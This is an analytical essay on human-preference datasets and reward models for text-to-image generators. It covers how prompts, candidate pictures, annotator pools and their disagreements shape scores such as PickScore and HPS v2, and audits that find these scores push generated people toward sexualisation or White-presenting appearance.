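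But the Isis prompt may not be contradictory. A master study is a copy that an artist makes to learn from an older painter, and many Renaissance painters worked hard to look realistic, so the user could have had a definite picture in mind. The generators also received the rewritten prompts, which no longer named the medium, so an oil painting would have appeared among the candidates only by chance. A glossy digital Isis would have failed to follow a prompt that named the medium, but it is a fair answer to the rewritten one. If annotators like it, the reward model learns that a regal Isis should look this way, and the annotators' taste determines the medium that the user had specified.

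Wu and colleagues also removed prompts that looked sexual or otherwise unsafe, first with a classifier and then with the stricter safety checker of DALL-E 2. Such classifiers also remove a lot of harmless text. When Wang and colleagues ran one from the same software package over DiffusionDB and checked the results by hand, only 36% of the flagged prompts were unsafe. Wu and colleagues used a lower cut-off, 0.4 instead of 0.5, which flags more prompts. As a result, annotators may never have compared, for example, two figure studies from a life-drawing class. Because of the second filter, OpenAI's rules for DALL-E 2 also limited the prompts on which annotators compared every other generator.

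### How the mix of prompts can reverse a score

The mix of prompt types can change the result even if nobody rewrites a prompt. Suppose a group of annotators with fixed tastes prefers a vivid picture to a muted one 80% of the time for fantasy scenes, but prefers the muted one 70% of the time for quiet watercolours. (The percentages are invented, but DiffusionDB does contain a request for a watercolour of a keeshond puppy in "muted colors".) Two teams each show these annotators 100 pairs of pictures, each pair with one vivid and one muted.

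| | Fantasy prompts | Watercolour prompts | Wins for muted colour | Average advantage of muted colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 80 | 20 | 16 + 14 = 30 | ln(30/70) = −0.85 |
| Team B | 20 | 80 | 4 + 56 = 60 | ln(60/40) = +0.41 |

The last column is the difference in score that the Bradley-Terry model would assign to muted colour if it used one value for all prompts. Team A would conclude that people dislike muted colour, and team B would conclude that they like it, though both teams asked the same people.

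A reward model takes the prompt as input, so it could learn separate values, about −1.39 for fantasy and +0.85 for watercolours. That helps, but the values still average −0.94 over team A's prompts and +0.40 over team B's, so a benchmark built from team A's prompts would lower the score of a generator with a muted palette, and one built from team B's would raise it. The country road is neither fantasy nor explicitly a watercolour, so the model has to extrapolate, probably from whichever kind of prompt was more common in training. If rewriting deletes the word "watercolour", the model can no longer distinguish the two kinds.

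Xu and colleagues' results include a reversal of this sort. On prompts from real users, Openjourney, a community version of Stable Diffusion, scores higher than DALL-E 2 on their measure, by 0.26 to 0.21. On COCO captions, DALL-E 2 scores far higher on the same measure, by 0.54 to −0.05. The prompts may not explain the whole reversal, because for the COCO test the team also shrank every picture to 256 by 256 pixels and chose each generator's settings separately. Still, a developer could have reported a win for either generator by choosing a suitable set of prompts.

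### Where the candidate pictures come from

The three preference datasets from 2023 drew their candidates from a small number of generators, many of them closely related.

| Dataset | Source of the candidate pictures |
|---|---|
| ImageReward | Stable Diffusion version 1, as run by DiffusionDB's users |
| Pick-a-Pic | Stable Diffusion 2.1, variants of Stable Diffusion XL, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 |
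| HPS v2, training and test | CogView2, DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, and COCO's photographs |
| HPS v2, test only | GLIDE, LAFITE, VQGAN+CLIP, VQ-Diffusion, FuseDream |

Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 is a tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, so every picture in Pick-a-Pic comes from one family of models. Wu and colleagues drew on a wider range of sources because they doubted that a score trained only on Stable Diffusion's pictures would work on others. Even so, about half the pictures in their dataset come from two versions of Stable Diffusion.

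Generators that learned from similar images tend to fill in an open prompt in similar ways. If both pictures show the road in golden evening light, the annotator can choose the one that renders it better but can't ask for drizzle. The limit is clearer with lettering, because generators of that period struggled to draw legible text. Annotators had little chance to prefer one typeface to another, and adding prompts for logos would mostly have produced comparisons between illegible ones.

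Developers can get around this by deliberately varying a feature. Because Kirstain and colleagues varied the guidance scale in their pairs, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture, they could learn that users usually preferred a value of 9 to a value of 3. The 2025 successor to HPS v2 broadened the candidates by adding Midjourney pictures and more photographs. To cover places and customs that generators rarely draw, some researchers write prompts from a community's own photographs.

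The reward model may also be unable to detect a difference that the annotators saw. HPS v2 takes pictures at 224 by 224 pixels, while Stable Diffusion's candidates were 512 by 512. Shrinking them discards about four-fifths of the pixels and may remove much of the brushwork or film grain that decided a close comparison. Wu and colleagues did not study how resolution affects people's preferences.

Developers sometimes discard the comparisons in which taste is easiest to see. Yang and colleagues measured the gap between PickScore's scores for the two pictures in each pair of Pick-a-Pic's second version. Most gaps were small, and in the small-gap pairs they examined, the pictures usually differed only in style, so another annotator could easily have chosen the other one. They regarded such pairs as noise. They tuned Stable Diffusion XL on 5,000 of the 850,000 pairs, selected for a wide gap in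 score and for clear, varied prompts. Human judges preferred the resulting pictures to those of a version tuned on all the pairs, by 54.8% to 37.0%, partly because they matched the prompt better. But a generator tuned this way learns mainly to include what the prompt describes, such as the cat in a picture of a cat knight, and learns much less about the style people prefer.

Candidate pictures can also differ in ways that developers didn't mean to measure. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. The researchers described all the faces as AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Participants tended to rank the photograph with the face they found more attractive above the other photograph. They did so even when asked to judge fidelity and quality, though less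 strongly than when asked for their aesthetic preference. If one candidate has a more attractive face, an annotator's judgment of image quality therefore partly reflects that attractiveness.

Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found in *From Preferences to Prejudice* that the human choices in both Pick-a-Pic and the HPS v2 dataset favour pictures of White people. They also built datasets with chosen mixes of gender and ethnicity to test whether a developer could steer a reward model this way. They recommend choosing the mix deliberately as a remedy, but this works only for attributes that someone has thought to list beforehand.

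### What an audit found in Pick-a-Pic

In *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024) drew ten random samples of 1,000 rows from the training data of Pick-a-Pic's first version and used an object detector to count what the user's preferred picture in each row contained. They found pornography, sexualised pictures of women and girls, and child sexual abuse material. Some of the prompts for these pictures had not asked for anything sexual. Kirstain and colleagues had screened the prompts against a list of banned phrases, but such a list can't catch content that the generator adds on its own.

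The users didn't necessarily want these pictures. The application had no way to record that both pictures were unacceptable, and after a tie the auditors counted one of the two at random. If both candidates were sexualised, a reward model learns almost nothing about sexualisation from the comparison, just as it learns nothing about colour from equally saturated pictures. The harm comes from pairs in which only one picture was sexualised and the user chose it. Because the audit looked only at preferred pictures, it can't show how common those pairs were.

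Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that at least the second version of the dataset contained enough harmful material to affect a generator trained on it. They tuned a generator on that whole version, drew 200 pictures from three short prompts about women, and labelled the harmful ones by hand. Harmful pictures increased by at least 30% on every prompt compared with the untuned generator. They don't say whether this is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points, and one of the prompts they call neutral contains a suggestive adjective. A generator tuned on their filtered pairs drew fewer harmful pictures than the untuned one.

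The dataset's creators promptly took it offline after Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues reported their findings. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an audit of reward models, again calls for better data collection. Researchers still use both versions of Pick-a-Pic. *FestDPO* (September 2026) uses the 851,293 pairs in the second version, and *Personalize at Test Time* (October 2026) fits personal reward models to the choices of the 631 most active users in the first.

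## How a few people's disagreements become one score

The 645,090 comparisons in HPS v2's training set came from only 50 labelers. Someone who prefers muted colours today will probably prefer them tomorrow, so a developer learns much less about the public's preferences from a labeler's ten-thousandth answer than from a new person's first.

### What 645,090 comparisons are worth

The effective sample size puts a number on this. It is the number of answers, each from a different randomly chosen person, that would estimate a population's average taste equally precisely. Suppose n people each give m answers to questions of one kind, such as muted or vivid colour. Let v be the variance of a single answer and ρ (rho) the correlation between two answers by the same person. In the variance of the average, each answer contributes v, and each ordered pair of answers by one person contributes a further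 ρv:

`[ nm·v + n·m(m − 1)·ρv ] / (nm)² = v · [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / (nm)`

The average of N answers from N different people would have a variance of v/N, so the effective sample size is

`N = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)`

A ρ of 0.05, used here for illustration, would mean a modest difference between people, about what you would get if half of them chose the muted picture 61% of the time and the other half 39%. Fifty labelers with 12,900 answers each would then have an effective sample size of about 1,000. The standard error on the population's average taste would be about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.06 points for 645,090 independent answers.

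Collecting more answers from the same labelers barely helps. As m grows, the formula approaches n/ρ, so the answers from these 50 labelers could never be worth more than 1,000 independent answers, while each additional labeler adds about 20. PickScore's training data has slightly fewer examples, but they come from 4,375 users. If ρ were the same and the users had contributed equally, those examples would be worth about 77,000 independent answers.

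The true ρ depends on what annotators are judging. It should be close to zero for extra fingers, which nearly everyone marks down, and higher for taste. At 0.2, the limit for 50 people falls to 250. Nobody can estimate ρ from the HPS v2 dataset, because Wu and colleagues did not track who made which choice. The six comparisons from one ranking of four pictures also overlap (if A is above B and B above C, then A is above C), so the real figure is lower still.

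### Bad luck and skewed recruitment

Suppose that 60% of a population prefers style X to style Y. A developer who recruits annotators at random can end up with a pool in which most people prefer Y. The table gives the chance of this, first for random recruitment and then for recruitment through a channel where only 45% of people prefer X. The share would fall from 60% to 45% if people who prefer X were a little over half as likely to sign up as people who prefer Y.

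| Pool size | Majority against X, random recruitment | Majority against X, skewed recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 29% | 61% |
| 50 | 5.7% | 72% |
| 500 | under 0.001% | 99% |

A larger pool of annotators solves the problem if they are recruited at random, but makes the wrong answer more certain if recruitment is skewed. Image preference datasets face errors from both small pools and skewed recruitment, since no team has drawn its annotators at random from the people who use image generators, and the annotators' age and schooling don't show how their taste is skewed.

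The usual check on a reward model can't detect either error. Developers set some comparisons aside before training and measure how often the model picks the same picture as the annotators. If the pool leans against X, so do the held-out comparisons, and a model that has learned this lean will score high accuracy. HPS v2's accuracy of 83.3% comes from a test set that the same team of annotators ranked. Wu and colleagues also chose their training settings to maximise accuracy on that test set, which probably inflates the figure slightly.

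Testing on choices made by a different pool of annotators is more informative. Ma and colleagues trained the model behind HPSv3 separately on each of three older datasets. Using the same model each time avoids the differences in model size that complicate the comparison between PickScore and ImageReward.

| Trained on | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPS v2 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.5% | 64.4% | 80.5% |
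| Pick-a-Pic | 61.0% | 70.6% | 80.2% |
| HPS v2 | 62.6% | 64.4% | 82.3% |

Each version does best on the test from its own dataset, by between 2 and 6 points. The datasets also differ in prompts, pictures and size, so it is unclear how much of this gap comes from the annotators' tastes. But a developer who saw only each version's result on its own dataset's test would overestimate how well each score applies to other people.

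### How often annotators agree

Xu and colleagues measured agreement for ImageReward on 40 prompts with 778 pairs of pictures. Two annotators chose the same picture 65.3% of the time, where random choice would give 50%. Two of the researchers agreed 71.2% of the time, give or take 11 points, so the difference between the groups may be due to chance. Annotators who had all passed the entry test differed on about a third of the pairs, although Xu and colleagues had expected objective criteria and shared social ethics to let ratings reach a consensus.

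Two annotators agreed much more often for HPS v2, 78.1% of the time, but its test set includes pictures from several weak generators, which nearly everyone rejects. Agreement was 93.1% when one picture came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from GLIDE, an early system with blurry output. It was only 61.6% when the pictures came from FuseDream and VQGAN+CLIP. Wu and colleagues found that agreement was generally lowest when the two generators were close in quality.

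The training set has no pictures from the weak generators. For test-set pairs from the four generators it does use, agreement rates range from 62.1% to 66.0%. So on the kind of pair that HPS v2 mostly learned from, its annotators agreed about as often as ImageReward's.

The agreement rate between labelers gives a rough idea of how many training comparisons go against the majority. If a share p of the labelers would choose the more popular picture of a pair, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 65% implies that p is about 0.77 if every pair is equally contested, and lower on average if some pairs are more contested than others. Since one person ranked each group of pictures, at least 22% of the training comparisons probably record a choice that most other labelers would not have made.

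ImageReward's figures look odd under the same formula. When p is at least one half, it is at least as large as p² + (1 − p)², so annotators should agree with the majority at least as often as they agree with one another. With 65.3% agreement between individuals, an annotator should side with the majority between 65% and 78% of the time, but Xu and colleagues report 53.9%. Their treatment of ties might explain the low figure, or it may be a mistake. Wu and colleagues repeat the 53.9% beside their own figure of 85.0%, which is consistent with the formula because it is above their 78.1% agreement between individuals.

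HPS v2's 83.3% accuracy also exceeds the 78.1% agreement between individuals, and Wu and colleagues explain that a model trained on many people can learn their average preference. That is right, but it's a smaller achievement than it sounds, because a model can do this by always siding with the majority. On a pair that splits people 70 to 30, two people agree 58% of the time, while a program that always picks the more popular picture agrees with 70% of people and never with the other 30%. HPS v2 also does worst on contested pairs. Its accuracy is 67.5% when comparing images from CogView2 and Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 51.5%, barely above chance, for FuseDream and VQGAN+CLIP.

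Agreement rates from different papers are hard to compare. Ma and colleagues report an average "convergence" of 59.9% for the HPS v2 dataset and 76.5% for their own. They define convergence only loosely, as agreement between annotators on pairs with the same prompt, and it is evidently a different measure from the 78.1% that Wu and colleagues report. Ma and colleagues' annotators also had to pass a test that compared their answers with those of professional artists, which would have raised the 76.5% figure.

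### Error, unclear instructions and taste

Two annotators can disagree because one of them clicked carelessly, they understood the task differently, or they like different pictures. An agreement rate of 65% could come from any mixture of these causes, but a developer can run some fairly cheap experiments to tell them apart.

The simplest way to separate slips from real disagreement is to show annotators the same pair again some weeks later, with left and right swapped. Suppose they repeat their own choice 82% of the time, as they would if each answer had a 10% chance of being a slip (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). If two different annotators agree only 65% of the time, slips can't explain all of their disagreement. Let t be the share of pairs on which their underlying choices match. Then 0.82t + 0.18(1 − t) = 0.65, so t is about 0.73, and their underlying choices differ on roughly 27% of pairs. It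 would take a further test to tell whether they differ in taste or in how they read the instructions.

A developer can test whether unclear instructions cause disagreement by giving clearer ones to a random half of the annotators. For HPS v2, the clearer instructions would ask separately which picture the annotator likes and which one most people would like. If agreement on each question is much higher than in the other half, much of the original disagreement came from annotators interpreting the task differently.

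ImageReward's instructions also leave room for judgment. Annotators are told to put fidelity and harmlessness above the match to the prompt, unless a picture clearly matches the prompt better and is only "slightly lacking" in the other two. Two careful annotators could apply this exception differently and produce opposite rankings, even if they like the same pictures. Ma and colleagues told annotators to consider fine detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities together, but didn't say how much each should count.

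An annotator's taste makes their choices consistent across pairs. Someone who chose the muted picture in ten pairs will probably choose the muted one in the eleventh. Careless clicks don't help predict later choices, except perhaps when the annotator tends to click on the left.

| Cause of disagreement | Same person, same pair, weeks later | Sharper instructions | That person's choices on other pairs |
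|---|---|---|---|
| Slips or indifference | Choice often changes | Little effect | No pattern |
| Unclear instructions | Choice usually stays | Agreement rises | Follow one reading of the task |
| Taste | Choice usually stays | Little effect | Follow features of the pictures |

This table groups indifference with slips only because an observer can't tell them apart. A person who finds two roads equally attractive and picks a different one each time hasn't made a mistake.

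The last column requires a record of who made each choice. Wu and colleagues had ten people rank each of their 400 test groups, partly to study how preferences vary. Without annotator identities, however, a reader can see how each vote split but not whether the same people were in the minority each time. Pick-a-Pic has the identities, but its users mostly judged pictures made for their own prompts, so few pairs have answers from several people.

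Ma and colleagues print two voting records, in which the quickest annotators answered in 0.9 and 1.3 seconds and the slowest took more than 22. A second is very little time to read a prompt and compare two pictures, though it might be enough if one picture is obviously broken. The records also count annotators' votes as correct or incorrect identifications of the synthetic picture, although under the written guideline they were supposed to choose the picture they preferred. If some annotators thought they were spotting fakes, part of the recorded agreement reflects something other than taste.

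### A preference that nobody holds

Say that X is the country road with poppies and strong light, and Y is the empty road. Sixty per cent of annotators choose X nine times in ten, and the other 40% choose Y nine times in ten. When a developer pools their comparisons, X wins

`0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58`

of them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap that best fits this rate is ln(0.58/0.42), or 0.32. The first group alone would have produced a gap of ln 9, or 2.20, and the second group a gap of −2.20. A gap of 0.32 describes a person who slightly prefers the poppies and would take the empty road 42% of the time. There is no such person among these annotators, all of whom have a strong preference.

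The pooled data look almost like noise. The reward model's lowest possible loss is 0.68, compared with 0.69 for always predicting 50%. Given each annotator's group, it could reach 0.33. Two random annotators agree 51% of the time, the same rate as if everyone had the mild 58% preference that the score describes. Showing annotators the same comparison twice can distinguish a population split into groups with strong preferences from one that shares a mild preference, because annotators with strong preferences repeat their own choice 82% of the time and those with the mild one only 51%.

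The number of annotators also matters more when their differences are this strong and lasting. Here ρ is about 0.63, so 50 annotators give at most as much information on this question as 79 independent answers, however many pairs of roads they compare.

So far the score has only understated how strongly people feel. Tuning the generator can turn it into something close to a decision for one side. Developers commonly maximise the score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, give the known solution for the best tuned model, and for a choice between two pictures it comes to

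`P(X) / P(Y) = [ P_ref(X) / P_ref(Y) ] × exp( gap / β )`

P_ref is the original generator's probability and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the original draws the two roads equally often. With β at 1, the tuned generator draws X 58% of the time, the same as X's share of the comparisons. With β at 0.1, the exponent is 3.2 and the generator draws X 96% of the time. The people who would choose the empty road, Y, nine times in ten get it about once in 26 pictures. Even if the original had drawn Y four times out of five, tuning with β at 0.1 would raise X's share of the pictures to 86%.

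The exact percentages won't carry over to practice, because real tuning stops before it reaches this optimum and a generator draws from a vast range of pictures instead of two. But a weak penalty should still let pictures with slightly higher scores make up nearly all of the output.

Tuning also magnifies chance differences in who is recruited. A random pool of 50 from this population will on average contain 30 people who like X. If it contains 24 instead, X wins 48.4% of the comparisons and the gap is −0.06. With β at 0.1, the tuned generator then draws X 35% of the time instead of 96%. Swapping six people in the pool would therefore change which country road the generator usually draws for everyone who types the prompt.

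### A score with a spread

HPSv3 has a way to represent doubt. The reward model gives each picture a mean μ and a spread σ instead of one fixed score, and treats the score as a draw from a normal distribution with that mean and spread. The predicted chance that picture 1 beats picture 2 is then the average of the Bradley-Terry probability over all possible draws:

`P(1 beats 2) = ∫∫ sigmoid(r1 − r2) · N(r1 | μ1, σ1) · N(r2 | μ2, σ2) dr1 dr2`

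If the means differ by 2 and the spreads are zero, the model predicts an 88% chance that the picture with the higher mean is preferred. With a spread of 2 on each picture, that chance drops to about 73%. On pairs where annotators are unpredictable, the model can therefore lower its loss by widening the spreads instead of moving the means closer together.

Ma and colleagues compared this loss with the ordinary one on the same network. Accuracy rose by 2.2 points on Pick-a-Pic's test, 0.7 on ImageReward's, 0.6 on their own and 0.1 on HPS v2's. These gains are small compared with the 10.6 points that a larger network added on their own test, and Ma and colleagues report no repeated runs that would show how much is chance. Accuracy also measures only whether the model picks the right picture, not whether the pictures it gives a wide spread are the ones people disagree about.

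Ma and colleagues introduced the spread to reduce the effect of uncertainty and errors in the annotators' labels, so they treat disagreement mainly as a fault in the data. A wide spread could come from careless annotators, opposed tastes, or a kind of picture the model has rarely seen. When they use HPSv3 to pick the best picture, they give each picture a single score and choose the one with the highest.

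Ignoring the spread at that stage could even make things worse for the minority. In the country road example, the model has to predict 58% for X. To do that, the means must differ by 0.32 if there is no spread, but by about 0.66 if each road has a spread of 2. With the larger gap, if a developer tunes the generator on the means alone with β at 1, it draws X 66% of the time instead of 58%.

The choice of training pairs removes much of the disagreement before the loss is calculated. Ma and colleagues kept only those of their own pairs with a confidence above 95%. Their published records include a vote of eight to one with a confidence of 0.98. If the rule were that at least eight of nine annotators must agree, a pair that splits the population 95 to 5 would pass 93% of the time. A 60 to 40 pair would pass only 7% of the time, and its votes would then look like consensus, nearly always for the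 majority's picture.

These pairs make up only 652,000 of the 1.52 million used to train the final model. The team added 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic, 120,000 from ImageReward, 150,000 from Midjourney users and 250,000 from the HPS v2 dataset, which it filtered using a separate model trained on a hand-picked "golden" set. Each added pair generally records one person's choice. More than half of the training data can therefore include genuine disagreement that can't be measured without repeated votes.

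### Several scores instead of one

Halpern and colleagues train several reward models, each with its own weight, and try to make the weights reproduce how annotators split. They call such a set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of outputs, the total weight of the reward models that prefer A equals the share of annotators who prefer A. In symbols, the set's prediction for a prompt x is

`p̂(x, A, B) = Σ_j α_j · 1[ r_j(x, A) > r_j(x, B) ]`

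where α_j is the weight of reward model r_j, and the last term is 1 if that model prefers A and 0 otherwise. The calibration error is the average squared difference between p̂ and the true share.

For the country road, two reward models are enough: one with a weight of 0.58 that scores X higher, and one with a weight of 0.42 that scores Y higher. The developer tunes a separate copy of the generator on each and, for every request, picks a copy at random according to the weights. Even with a very weak penalty, X appears about 58% of the time, because one copy produces almost only X and the other almost only Y. The weights are 58 and 42 instead of 60 and 40 because annotators sometimes chose against their usual taste, and the method reproduces those choices too.

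A developer could also show the user one picture from each copy, or let the user choose a copy. Halpern and colleagues suggest random selection particularly for creative work, and give image generation as an example. But on highly contested or sensitive questions, they would often prefer a neutral answer or a refusal over faithfully reproducing how people split.

A small number of reward models can come reasonably close to matching how people split on each pair of images. The proof uses k randomly drawn annotators, treating each one's own preferences as a reward model with equal weight. On a pair where a share p prefers A, the expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With k at 25 the bound is 0.01, a typical miss of at most 10 percentage points. As with pool size, the error comes from using a random sample of people to represent everyone. However, Halpern and colleagues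 prove that no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated set in general, even for a single prompt with all the true shares known, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

They also prove that a developer can remove extreme reward models with a limited loss of calibration, using only the set itself. The guarantee is weak where people disagree a lot. Suppose the best single reward model disagrees with a random annotator on 22% of pairs, roughly as in HPS v2. If the theorem's threshold factor is 3, a model counts as extreme only when it disagrees with annotators on more than 66% of pairs, and the theorem still allows such models to hold up to half of the total weight.

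The practical method builds the set one model at a time.

1. Train a reward model on the share of annotators who preferred each output, instead of on the majority's verdict.
2. For every pair, subtract the current set's prediction from the observed share.
3. Train the next reward model on what is left over.
4. Recalculate all the weights, and stop when the error on held-out pairs no longer falls.

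Halpern and colleagues tried this on four text datasets, with up to eight reward models each. In one dataset, PersonalLLM, the annotators were ten scoring models rather than people. They compared the results with the best possible single reward model that picks one option from every pair, always the one the majority prefers. Sets of two to four models had a lower calibration error than this baseline on all four datasets, and the gains levelled off at about six models.

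How impressive this is depends on how divided the annotators were. In the dataset MultiPref, the majority averaged 63%. On a pair that splits 63 to 37, a single definite verdict has a squared error of 0.37², or 0.14, and two annotators picked at random would already beat it, with an expected error of 0.12. On summaries of Reddit posts, the majority averaged 84%. Beating the single verdict on a pair with that split would take six random annotators, so success with two to four trained models is more impressive there. The comparison also leaves out a single Bradley-Terry model that reports probabilities, which could easily predict 58% for the road. That model's problems start in tuning. Halpern and colleagues compared the reward models by using each one to rank 100 sampled answers per prompt, without tuning separate language models. The rankings differed, though least for the Reddit summaries.

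Nobody can identify the hidden groups of annotators from the finished set, because different populations can produce the same comparisons. Suppose half of one population ranks three pictures A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, while in a second population all six possible orders are equally common. Every pair splits 50 to 50 in both populations. But nobody in the first population likes B best, while a third of the second does, so a developer can't tell from pairs alone whether to offer B. Having annotators rank the pictures or choose the best of more than two would help, and both ImageReward and HPS v2 collected rankings before breaking them into pairs.

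A calibrated set reproduces the views of the annotators it learned from, including any skew in their recruitment. It also needs pairs with more than one judgement, which rules out most of the image data from 2023. The test part of the HPS v2 dataset qualifies, with ten judgements on each of 15,300 pairs. That is more pairs than MultiPref has, but they cover only 400 prompts. Ma and colleagues' data, with 9 to 19 votes per pair, would be even better if the contested pairs stay in.

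## What optimising the score does to the people depicted

The prompt "photo of a doctor working in a hospital" leaves the doctor's race and gender open, so the generator must choose them. If a reward model scores pictures of some groups higher than pictures of others, optimising the score can change who appears as the doctor, although nobody asked for a change. *Bias at the End of the Score*, a 2026 audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues, tested several widely used scores for this effect.

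### Changing the noise instead of the generator

Tuning a generator changes the weights it uses for every prompt, which makes it hard to trace a change in one picture back to the score. Abdel Magid and colleagues instead used reward-based noise optimisation (ReNO), which keeps the weights fixed and adjusts only the random noise that a picture starts from.

1. Draw random noise and generate a picture from it.
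2. Score the picture with the reward model.
3. Trace the score back through the picture and the generator to find the small change in the noise that would raise it fastest.
4. Make that change, generate the picture again, and repeat for 100 rounds.

Each round replaces the current noise ε_t with

`ε_(t+1) = ε_t + η · ∇[ K(ε_t) + λ · R(G(ε_t, p), p) ]`

G is the generator, p is the prompt and R is the reward model. The gradient ∇ is the direction in which the bracketed expression increases fastest, and η is the step size. K keeps the noise close to the kind the generator normally starts from, and λ sets the weight given to the score.

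The first and last pictures come from the same generator and prompt, so any difference between them comes from the change in the noise. The researchers used three generators that produce a picture in a single step, which keeps the amount of computation low. They did not test generators tuned on the scores, so their results apply most directly to developers who use ReNO to improve individual pictures.

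They ran ReNO with PickScore, ImageReward, HPS v2 and LAION's aesthetic predictor, and with CLIP, which was not trained on annotators' comparisons. As a control, they used a fixed formula, not learned from data, that measures the fine detail in each 8-by-8-pixel block of a picture. If optimising this formula changed the people depicted as much as optimising PickScore did, the cause would be the procedure rather than the score.

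Abdel Magid and colleagues describe the control inconsistently. In the main text it rewards fine detail, but the formula in their supplement rewards the absence of detail. The difference could affect a study of nudity, because bare skin is usually smoother than patterned clothing. The researchers acknowledge that even a formula like this may favour some visual features.

### Sexualised pictures

For the first test, Abdel Magid and colleagues wrote prompts that combined two genders, six racial or ethnic groups and 35 everyday activities, such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". Simpler prompts omitted some of these details. A separate classifier rated each picture on a four-level scale from neutral to high, and the researchers counted everything above neutral as sexual or otherwise unsafe.

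Optimising against PickScore raised the share of flagged pictures by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects, compared with the same pictures before optimisation. The largest increase, 25 points, came with the generator PixArt-α.

A classifier could flag women more readily than men in similar clothes, and the researchers warn that such classifiers may treat some bodies differently. So they also measured bare skin, excluding the face, as a share of the visible person. Under PickScore, this share rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men, so the classifier's bias probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

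PickScore produced the largest increase of all the scores, including the control. Abdel Magid and colleagues report the control's results only as bars in a chart, but the ordering shows that the procedure alone can't account for PickScore's effect. PickScore's training data is an obvious possible cause, since Pick-a-Pic contains sexualised pictures of women that nobody had requested. But it can't be the only cause, because ImageReward and LAION's predictor, which did not learn from Pick-a-Pic, produced a similar gap between women and men with one of the three generators.

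### Changes in race and gender

To test race, Abdel Magid and colleagues needed pictures of, for example, a Black female doctor generated from a prompt that didn't mention race. Generators rarely produce such pictures, so the researchers searched for noise that would. They used another generator to make three reference pictures for each combination of 15 occupations, four racial groups and two genders. They then adjusted the noise over 400 rounds until CLIP rated the picture as similar to the references. The search sometimes failed, so the groups started with unequal numbers of pictures.

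From each of these starting points they ran ReNO and compared the person's apparent race before and after.

| Score | Non-White pictures that became White-presenting | Trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| HPS v2 | 89.2% | Yes |
| ImageReward | 76.1% | Yes |
| CLIP | 36.2% | No |

Pictures that started out White-presenting overwhelmingly stayed that way. Suppose a generator shows 20 non-White doctors in every 100 pictures. At the rate for HPS v2, about two would be left after optimisation. (The true number could be higher, because noise found by a long search may be easier to disturb than ordinary noise.)

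Despite that fragility, there is good evidence that the score itself drives the change. When Abdel Magid and colleagues set λ to −1, so that ReNO lowered the score instead of raising it, non-White subjects mostly kept their apparent race, and under HPS v2 and ImageReward more of the other subjects became Black-presenting. If any disturbance simply pushed the picture back to a default of mostly White doctors, lowering the score would have produced White doctors too.

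The table is less reliable as a measure of how much preference training adds. The researchers set the weight λ to 5 for HPS v2, 1 for ImageReward and 0.01 for CLIP, and these scores also run on different scales. Nobody knows whether optimising for CLIP would have changed more of the people depicted if it had influenced the images as strongly as the other scores did.

The labels are another weak point. Abdel Magid and colleagues used CLIP to turn each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content. They compared this with the average embeddings of portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had reported their own race and gender, and gave the picture the label of the nearest average. But an embedding also reflects lighting and background. If optimisation makes a picture look more like a bright studio portrait, its label could change even if the person's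 face changes little. The example pictures do show changes in people's appearance, but the researchers report no check of the labels against human judgement.

Optimising against ImageReward also turned more than 39% of female-presenting subjects male-presenting, and optimising against CLIP did so for more than 26%. The prompts may not have been fully gender-neutral, since the templates for eight of the 15 occupations include "her" or "his", as in a chef cooking in "her" kitchen.

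### How the scores rate matched pictures

If raising the score tends to turn people White, pictures of White people should already score higher. The second part of the audit tested this on sets of synthetic pictures that differ mainly in the person's race or gender, though some also differ in details such as earrings or facial hair. Abdel Magid and colleagues scored every picture in a set with the same prompt, then fitted

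`score = β0 + β1·race + β2·gender + β3·(race × gender) + error`

The scores were rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, so a β2 of 0.3 would mean that women scored 0.3 standard deviations higher than men for that prompt. The last β measures differences that depend on both attributes, such as a penalty for Black women that Black men and White women don't face.

Within each set, HPS v2 and ImageReward generally ranked White subjects highest and Asian subjects lowest. They did so even for prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person", so they were not simply matching White faces with flattering words. VQAScore, which uses a question-answering model to estimate whether the picture shows what the prompt describes, does seem to do that. It ranked White subjects highest for positive words and much lower for negative ones. CLIP generally ranked Black subjects last.

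On average, about 27 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps in score named an occupation. Scores for an occupation were usually higher for the gender that makes up most of its US workforce in Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. However, men also scored higher in a substantial number of occupations with a female majority, while women did not score higher in those with a male majority. The gaps shrank when pictures showed a uniform or a workplace, which suggests that gender serves as a clue to the occupation when there are few others.

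This pattern doesn't mean that the scores reflect American taste, because most nurses are women in many countries and similar figures from elsewhere might fit just as well. The pattern could also arise without any annotator thinking that men make better pilots. In captioned images from the web, the word "pilot" appears mostly beside men, so a network trained on them could give a male pilot a higher score because he fits the word better.

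### Whether the annotators are the cause

Abdel Magid and colleagues conclude that these scores are not neutral measures of quality, and their results support that. But the audit can't show that the annotators' preferences are responsible, because it compares existing scores without varying the annotator pool. HPS v2 and PickScore used different annotators, but they also differ in their prompts, candidate pictures and instructions.

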